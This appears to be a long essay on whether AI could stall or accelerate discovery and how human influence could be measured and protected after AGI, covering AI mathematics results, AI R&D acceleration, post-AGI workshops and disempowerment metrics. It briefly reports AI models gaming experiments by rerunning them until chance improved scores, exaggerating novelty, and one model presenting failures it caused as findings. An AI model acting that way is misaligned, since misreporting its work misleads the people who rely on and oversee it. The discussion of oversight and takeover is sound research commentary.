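- No company, government or AI system has a strong enough incentive to close the gap, whether by training people, improving AI or lifting a ban.

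Progress could continue without people if AI could do the research. It could also continue if people kept learning, because they could still make discoveries with AI's help. It could stall only if AI displaced human learning before it could replace human discovery.

AI could plausibly become good at giving advice without being able to do research, because advice mostly requires known facts. An AI could become as good as the best doctors at prescribing existing drugs and still be unable to find a new one. Its skill at prescribing would put many students off medicine. A knowledge collapse would do the most damage to progress in this situation, because AI would depend on the people it had discouraged from learning.

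It is much harder to explain why nobody would close the gap. Once bacteria became resistant to the old antibiotics, a company that found a new one could sell it worldwide, so it would pay well for anyone who could still do the research. Training new researchers might take a decade or more, and longer if few teachers were left. A stall could therefore last for a generation even if everybody wanted to end it. For it to last indefinitely, the cost of restarting research would always have to exceed the reward. This is more plausible for basic research, because a company can't patent a law of nature. Universities do much of that research with public money, and a government that no longer needed educated citizens might stop funding it.

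A ban on AI research would face a similar problem. The longer other countries stood still, the more one country could gain by breaking the ban. A world government or an alliance of all the major powers might enforce it anyway, but would have to keep doing so for as long as the stall lasted.

Progress might be hardest to restart if it stalled in AI research itself. Suppose AI became good enough to write nearly all the code at AI companies, which then stopped hiring beginners, but it never became good enough to design its own successor. Once the senior researchers retired, nobody could design that successor, and AI would stay just short of being able to do without human researchers. But a few thousand people would probably be enough to close that gap, and AI companies could afford to train them. Progress would stall this way only if the gap took decades to close or if companies didn't notice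 it until their experts had gone.

### A model of self-feeding knowledge

Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, reaches a stall by another route. In this model, knowledge produces more knowledge, and the basic equation doesn't distinguish between people and AI:

Change in v per year = av²(1 − bv) − cv

- v is the rate at which a civilisation produces knowledge, such as the number of patent applications a year.
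- a is how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the production of more.
- b is a brake from limited resources and environmental damage, which sets a ceiling of 1/b on production.
- c is the rate at which knowledge is lost, because it goes out of date, people resist using it, or false information drowns it out.

Production rises only if av(1 − bv) is greater than c. The expression v(1 − bv) has a maximum of 1/(4b), reached when production is at half its ceiling. If a is less than 4bc, production therefore falls to zero from any starting point, which Dolgonosov calls collapse.

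If a is larger than 4bc, the outcome depends on where production starts. In one example, bc is a twentieth of a. A civilisation that starts at 5% of the ceiling produces less and less until it stops, while one that starts at 10% climbs to a plateau at about 95%. One that starts at four times the ceiling falls back to the same plateau. Dolgonosov counts this last case as decline but not collapse, because production continues.

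Dolgonosov compares the model with international patent applications, which levelled off at around 300,000 a year by about 2020. With the chosen values, a is more than six times 4bc, so patenting is far from collapse. A decline would become self-sustaining only if applications fell by about 96%, to roughly 12,500 a year, or if knowledge went out of use in about 16 years instead of 100.

These margins depend on uncertain values. The 100-year lifetime of knowledge is a rough guess about technologies, not an estimate from the patent data. The curve also starts in 1900, although the international patent system began in 1978 and Dolgonosov uses the data only from 1998. Many other models could produce a similar S-shaped curve. Patent applications also measure how often companies seek legal protection as well as how much they discover.

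Dolgonosov expects AI to strengthen the feedback between old and new knowledge, but also to use more resources and create more noise. If resource use and noise grow faster than the feedback, knowledge production eventually falls to zero, even after a long period of success. In Dolgonosov's example, this takes about 2.1 million units of time, or more than eight million years at the four years per unit used for patents. The result therefore has little practical importance.

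The most immediate limit in this account is heat, because computing turns electricity into heat and the planet can get rid of only so much. Dolgonosov suggests moving energy-intensive production into space. Checking new results would also become a bottleneck until AI took over most of that work from people. Dolgonosov says that humans cannot disappear from the process completely, although nothing in the equation requires their involvement.

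Jones's model has no such point below which discovery stops by itself. Constant human effort always produces some discoveries, even if each takes longer than the last. In Dolgonosov's model, a low rate of discovery can end discovery for good because there is no independent supply of effort to restart it. Like the trap in the knowledge-collapse model, this is hard to reconcile with how people built up knowledge from next to nothing.

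### Hundreds of proofs

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can replace human discovery. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000. At that price, research effort can grow about as fast as spending on computers.

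By early December, AI had helped solve far more famous problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. One of the 2026 results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, by an Anthropic employee working with internal versions of Claude.

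AI can therefore make major discoveries in mathematics, and a shortage of people able to prove theorems would no longer stop the field. But people still chose the problems, and the models were trained on centuries of human work. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Reusing an old idea can thus be a discovery if nobody had seen that it applied.

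The pace may not last. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a warning that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that they could become scarce. Jones's φ would then fall for a while. But proofs also raise new questions, so the long-run pace depends on whether AI or people can recognise which ones are worth answering, since even a large number of theorems on dull questions would add little progress.

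In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he is confident that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many uses for them, some of them practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of research, unless people are happy to leave both understanding and application to AI.

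### Fields that need experiments

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof within hours. A medical trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years when AI designs it. AI could reduce the delay by choosing better drugs to test, running many trials at once or replacing some of them with simulations, but researchers have to test the simulations against real patients before relying on them. Experiments also need laboratories, materials and, for now, people to handle them, so discovery could speed up much less in medicine than in mathematics.

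Slow experiments would not usually stall progress. If AI doubled the share of clinical trials that succeeded, medicine would advance faster even if each trial took as long as it does today. Progress would nearly stop only in a field that lost the people who ran its experiments and had no robots to replace them.

Experiments on AI run on computers, so they are easier to automate than experiments on patients. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 AI agents that wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks, mostly about small language models. The agents shared a preprint server, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. In the first of the 35 laboratories, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents checked results reliably when they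 ran the code, but had few new ideas. The restriction to small models made checking easy and may also have left fewer important things to find.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate research, and they disagree about how far they have got. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the lab's production code by then, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a new model. The lab credited that model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

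According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements can be true. If programmers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try and checking results, AI that wrote the code instantly would only double their speed. Any such gain could also be too recent to appear in the October report. More frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial reason to praise his lab's technology.

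An outside assessment of Anthropic found a clearer effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't judge this for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

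AI's results on whole research projects are less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, asked two models to invent a new way of improving language models after their initial training. They compared the results with those of a human-written paper that neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

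GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains once Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and exaggerated how new their methods were. Two later models had probably seen the paper in training but still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

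This was a demanding comparison because the human paper was a published success that many human researchers would also fail to match in a single attempt. The test covered only one invention, so it can't show how often AI would succeed across the field. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

Epoch has also tested models on its own everyday work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October, the two best models met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for employees. They were better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

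*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested in November fully met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% overall, 17 points above the best result in October. If the two rounds are comparable, models are quickly approaching that standard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

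AI's weaknesses in judgement don't contradict its results in mathematics. An open mathematical problem comes with a precise question and a clear test of success, whereas a researcher at Epoch has to decide what to ask and whether a surprising number is a discovery or a mistake. Outside mathematics, AI in late 2026 could already discourage people from learning some skills but couldn't yet replace researchers completely. A stall is conceivable in that situation if nobody has enough reason to close the gap, but AI companies do have enough reason and are openly trying to build automated researchers.

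### Whose problems would AI solve?

An economy run mostly by AI would probably keep innovating as long as firms or countries competed. A cheaper chip is valuable whether a person or an AI system buys it. Layoffs could reduce demand for consumer goods, but owners and governments would still pay for research that gave them an advantage. AI systems with goals of their own would also have reasons to develop better technology, since it helps with almost any goal.

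Innovation could slow if competition ended. A company that owned every power station would gain less from inventing a better one than a newcomer would, because the invention would partly replace income it already had. A ruler might ban research that could arm a rival or disrupt a society the ruler was content with. But a monopoly or a ban would have to be worldwide to stop progress, and even then an unexpected disaster could make those in charge want new technology again.

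Innovation could continue but neglect most people's needs. Companies already have more reason to study a mild illness common among the rich than a fatal one among the poor. If owners and AI companies did most of the spending, AI might develop better chips and cooling systems while making little progress on diseases whose sufferers couldn't pay for treatment.

People with a small share of income could still get some benefit from research, because work on a disease also helps those who didn't pay for it once the resulting drug is cheap to copy. But they would have little control over which problems were researched first, and if they no longer understood the research, they might not know what to ask for.

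People would keep more influence wherever research still depended on them. If AI couldn't test a drug without human patients, technicians and doctors, those people could refuse to take part in research they objected to. A robot laboratory or a reliable simulation of the human body would speed up discovery but remove that influence.

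## Can human influence be protected without slowing progress?

A government could protect laboratory technicians' influence by requiring research companies to employ them even after robots could do the work better, but this would probably delay new drugs. Other protections would slow progress much less, and a few might not slow it at all. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and studying how to keep whole social systems aligned with human interests.

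### What the proposals would involve

Kulveit and colleagues want measurements beyond the labour share, such as how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A national statistics office could ask about this in its business surveys, but companies would first have to record which purchases their AI had made alone. Another possible measure is the complexity of new laws, a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

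Governments could set limits that keep AI out of certain decisions or positions. They could require human oversight of critical decisions, stop AI systems from owning assets, or tax the revenue they generate. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes a US federal law that would keep identifiable people in control of decisions made with AI. A person refused disability benefits after an AI assessed their claim might then be able to find the official responsible. Congress would have to pass the law, and agencies would have to keep staff who understood the claims well enough to overrule the AI.

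People could also gain influence by using AI themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that faithfully advocate for a person's interests. A tenant's delegate could read a sixty-page lease, find the clauses that break local law and bargain with the landlord's AI. Legislators might have to require that it serve the tenant rather than a letting agency that paid for recommendations. Political delegates could face more resistance. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that governments were unlikely to let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise effective protests.

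Political parties can use AI to hear from more people. The Japanese party Team Mirai turns citizens' conversations with an AI chatbot into law, according to *Supercooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's account of a July 2026 workshop on AI and democracy. This could give people who never attend public meetings a say in legislation. But whoever summarises the conversations influences which complaints legislators notice, so outsiders would need a way to check the summaries.

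The remaining proposal is research on what Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems responsive to human values. Making each AI obey its user doesn't guarantee this, just as careful drivers can still produce a traffic jam. Universities and research funders would probably have to lead, because no single company would profit much from the research. After a 2025 talk by the legal scholar Kirthana Singh Khurana, audience members suggested studying how corporations stop serving the people they are meant to serve, and how people have tried to correct this. Duvenaud also mentions training AI models only on text from before a date such as 1950 and testing how well they predict what happened next. Such a model might help forecast the effects of policies, though no earlier economy could do without human work.

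### Which protections would slow discovery?

The effect on progress depends largely on whether a measure applies to research or to something else.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Likely effect on discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of unsupervised AI spending | Statistics offices, companies | Almost none |
| A person decides every refusal of benefits | Legislatures, agencies | Very small |
| A person approves every automated experiment | Regulators, laboratories | Slows it, increasingly so as AI improves |
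| Tax on AI use | Finance ministries | Slows it, unless research is exempt |
| Public fund that owns shares in AI companies | Legislatures | Small, unless heavy taxes pay for it |
| AI delegates and better public deliberation | Developers, parties, parliaments | Small, unless people choose limits |

Suppose an AI takes three hours to plan a chemistry experiment and a person takes one hour to approve it. Approval makes the process a third longer. If a later AI needs only three minutes, the same approval makes the process 21 times as long. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits of this kind as stopgaps. One reason such limits are only temporary is that the pressure to drop them grows as AI improves. The laboratory could instead ask a person to approve a programme of a thousand experiments. She would lose control of the individual steps but keep some control over the purpose of the research, and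 the work would slow only a little.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. This would raise the price of automated research along with everything else AI does. A government could exempt laboratories, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary work as research.

Wider ownership interferes less with research. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend without telling any laboratory what to do. The main obstacle is scale, since paying everybody on Earth $10,000 a year would cost more than $80 trillion, most of what the world now produces. Rapid growth could make that affordable, but people would have to secure their claim while they still had leverage. Duvenaud also warns that if everyone lives on a fixed pool of public money, one group's gain becomes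 another's loss, so people have less reason to tolerate each other's influence. Giving people shares that the state could not easily reassign might reduce this danger.

AI delegates, better deliberation and better pooling of human knowledge shouldn't slow discovery by themselves. Making AI advice less precise, however, would lead to worse decisions for a while. People with more influence might also use it to stop things, as some Ohio towns did when they banned data centres. A society that chose slower progress in this way would still have protected human influence, so not every slowdown is a failure.

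### Why one country may lose ground

A country that limits AI when other countries don't bears the whole cost itself. If it required a person to approve every crane movement at its ports, shipping companies could use an automated port across the border, and some investment and tax revenue would follow them. In the long run the country might also be less able to pay for its defence, which would worry its government more than losing a port.

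At a workshop in July 2025, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that competition can make even seemingly harmless technologies bad for people, by giving an advantage to states that limit their citizens' welfare. Schaeffer (2025), a researcher who attended, wrote in the notes *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* that it was hard to tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, gave a more useful reply. He used evolutionary game theory, which models which strategies survive repeated competition, to show that welfare can persist if only two states compete. This is somewhat reassuring if the United States and China are the only serious rivals, but less so if there are a dozen.

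Duvenaud expects politicians to keep promising human oversight without delivering it, because any party in power would face the same competition. This may be too pessimistic about modest limits. In the model of the AI layoff trap, firms automate more than is good for their own profits, so a well-chosen tax would leave them better off. Firms that export most of what they make would benefit less, because their customers are not the workers they lay off.

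An agreement between countries could remove much of the disadvantage, but it would need to cover several things:

- Every country able to build or run the most capable AI, since companies could otherwise move to one that had not signed.
- Armies and police as well as businesses. A government that feared a rival's automated army would have a strong reason to cheat.
- Verification. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but not whether the official who signs a decision really made it.
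- Taxes and trade, so that companies could not shift AI profits to a tax haven or undercut members from outside.
- The position of citizens. Two governments could keep their promises to each other perfectly while both learned to do without their own people.

Rodriguez and Cox describe "Plan A", a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down, in their summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2026. The plan aims to spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Economic growth would still roughly double every year, so the plan would sacrifice little progress by historical standards. It would give people time to build other protections, but only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, and most people would still lose the influence that comes from being needed at work.

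### Three workshops on life after AGI

Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised the July 2025 workshop to look for stable arrangements in which people could do well after AGI. The speakers offered several possibilities but no agreed answer. Richard Ngo suggested that very unequal beings might live together somewhat as parents and children do. Beatrice Erkers, of the Existential Hope programme, presented one future in which countries coordinate to limit autonomous AI and another in which technology develops in a decentralised way. In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith considered limiting the forms competition could take.

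Duvenaud thought there was "basically no plan or positive vision out there", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. In his view, nobody had proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI, and the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held. He also worried that the workshop would make it look as if experts were calmly handling the problem.

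The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* set out a draft programme that included Korinek on economics and Millidge on whether competition leads to recognisable values. One organiser wrote afterwards that nobody yet had good answers, but that participants were starting to converge on useful ways of approaching the question. A participant complained that there had been fairly little specific discussion of economics and politics, mostly because it was nobody's job to work on them.

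The question at the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026, was still whether any stable political system could preserve human values that give no competitive advantage. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists planned speakers including Christiano on "a typical, reasonably-good future" and Krueger on how to pause AGI. The organisers do not appear to have published any conclusions.

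The lack of a plan is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because few people have worked on the problem and nobody in 1800 could have described how a modern welfare state would work. But the people who built welfare states could correct their mistakes over generations, under pressure from workers and voters, and that pressure might no longer exist in the future discussed at the workshops.

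### Counting who can decide

If nobody knows which arrangement would be stable, it is even more important to notice when people are losing influence. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) observe that there are no widely accepted measures of this. Their approach uses decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

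For example, a planning committee of five decides by majority, so any three members form a minimal coalition. The committee always has ten such coalitions, but replacing people with AI changes who is in them.

| Committee | Trios of people only | Mixed trios | Trios of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

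When a third AI replaces a person in a five-member group that decides by majority vote, the two remaining people can no longer settle a vote on their own, and the three AIs can. A count of human members would show only a drop from three to two.

In the RAND model, the loss of human influence ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human jury that must be unanimous also has only one decisive coalition, made up of all the jurors, so the number of coalitions is a poor measure of human influence unless one also knows who is in them. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for matters such as defence and critical infrastructure.

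None of these counts would show whether an AI had chosen the options. If an AI narrowed forty possible hospital sites to three before five people voted, every coalition would still consist of humans. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this agenda control and considers it the subtlest way people could lose influence. He would also track how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. As of June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making.

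Other attempts measure related things. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a combined measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI in *The AI Power Disparity Index*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that the score doesn't show how that influence is distributed among people. A low score also wouldn't show whether people could recover lost influence. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily disempower anyone. A programmer who has AI write all her code may be able to build far more of what she wants.

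In the 2025 interview, Duvenaud also mentioned a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which does not appear to have any published results. Sharma and colleagues' measurements are still the most substantial of 2026, but they cover individual conversations with Claude rather than people's influence over institutions.

### A city where officials sign everything

Suppose a city spends $1 billion a year and reports the share that people direct. Officials approve $900 million and an AI system pays the remaining $100 million automatically, so the city reports 90%.

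The city can raise this figure without giving anyone more influence. An official could sign one annual budget covering the remaining $100 million and leave the AI to make thousands of purchases within it. The figure would rise to 100%, but the AI would buy the same things as before. Officials could also sign all the contracts the AI drafted without reading them. The figure also depends on whether the city counts money or decisions. If people chose ten contracts worth $600 million and AI made 50,000 payments worth $400 million, people would direct 60% of the money but only 0.02% of the decisions.

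A falling share can be just as misleading. Officials might let the AI order road salt and printer paper, and use the time saved to ask residents where to build a new school. People would direct less of the city's spending but have more influence over what mattered to them. If the mayor decided everything alone, the share would be 100% even though residents had no say.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests detecting empty approvals by sending overseers cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. If inspectors planted 100 overpriced contracts and officials noticed only 20, their signatures would be weaker evidence of oversight than the 90% figure suggested. A commenter on the post adds that institutions can fail even after someone spots a problem, because they respond slowly or fear legal liability. Officials might also learn what planted contracts look like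 and check only those.

The city could learn more by having officials make their own choice on a random sample of contracts before they see the AI's recommendation. Boudreaux similarly writes down his ideas before he asks a model, because he worries that he will otherwise accept whatever it gives him. Suppose officials disagreed with the AI on 200 of 1,000 contracts, and the city followed their original choice on 30 of them. Their view would have prevailed in only 15% of the cases where it could make a difference.

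That still wouldn't show that anything was wrong, because the officials may have changed their minds for good reasons. It would matter more whether they could take over again if the AI's advice got worse. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess this ability, which depends on keeping people with the necessary expertise. The city could test it by running its purchasing without AI for one week a year, though work would be slower that week.
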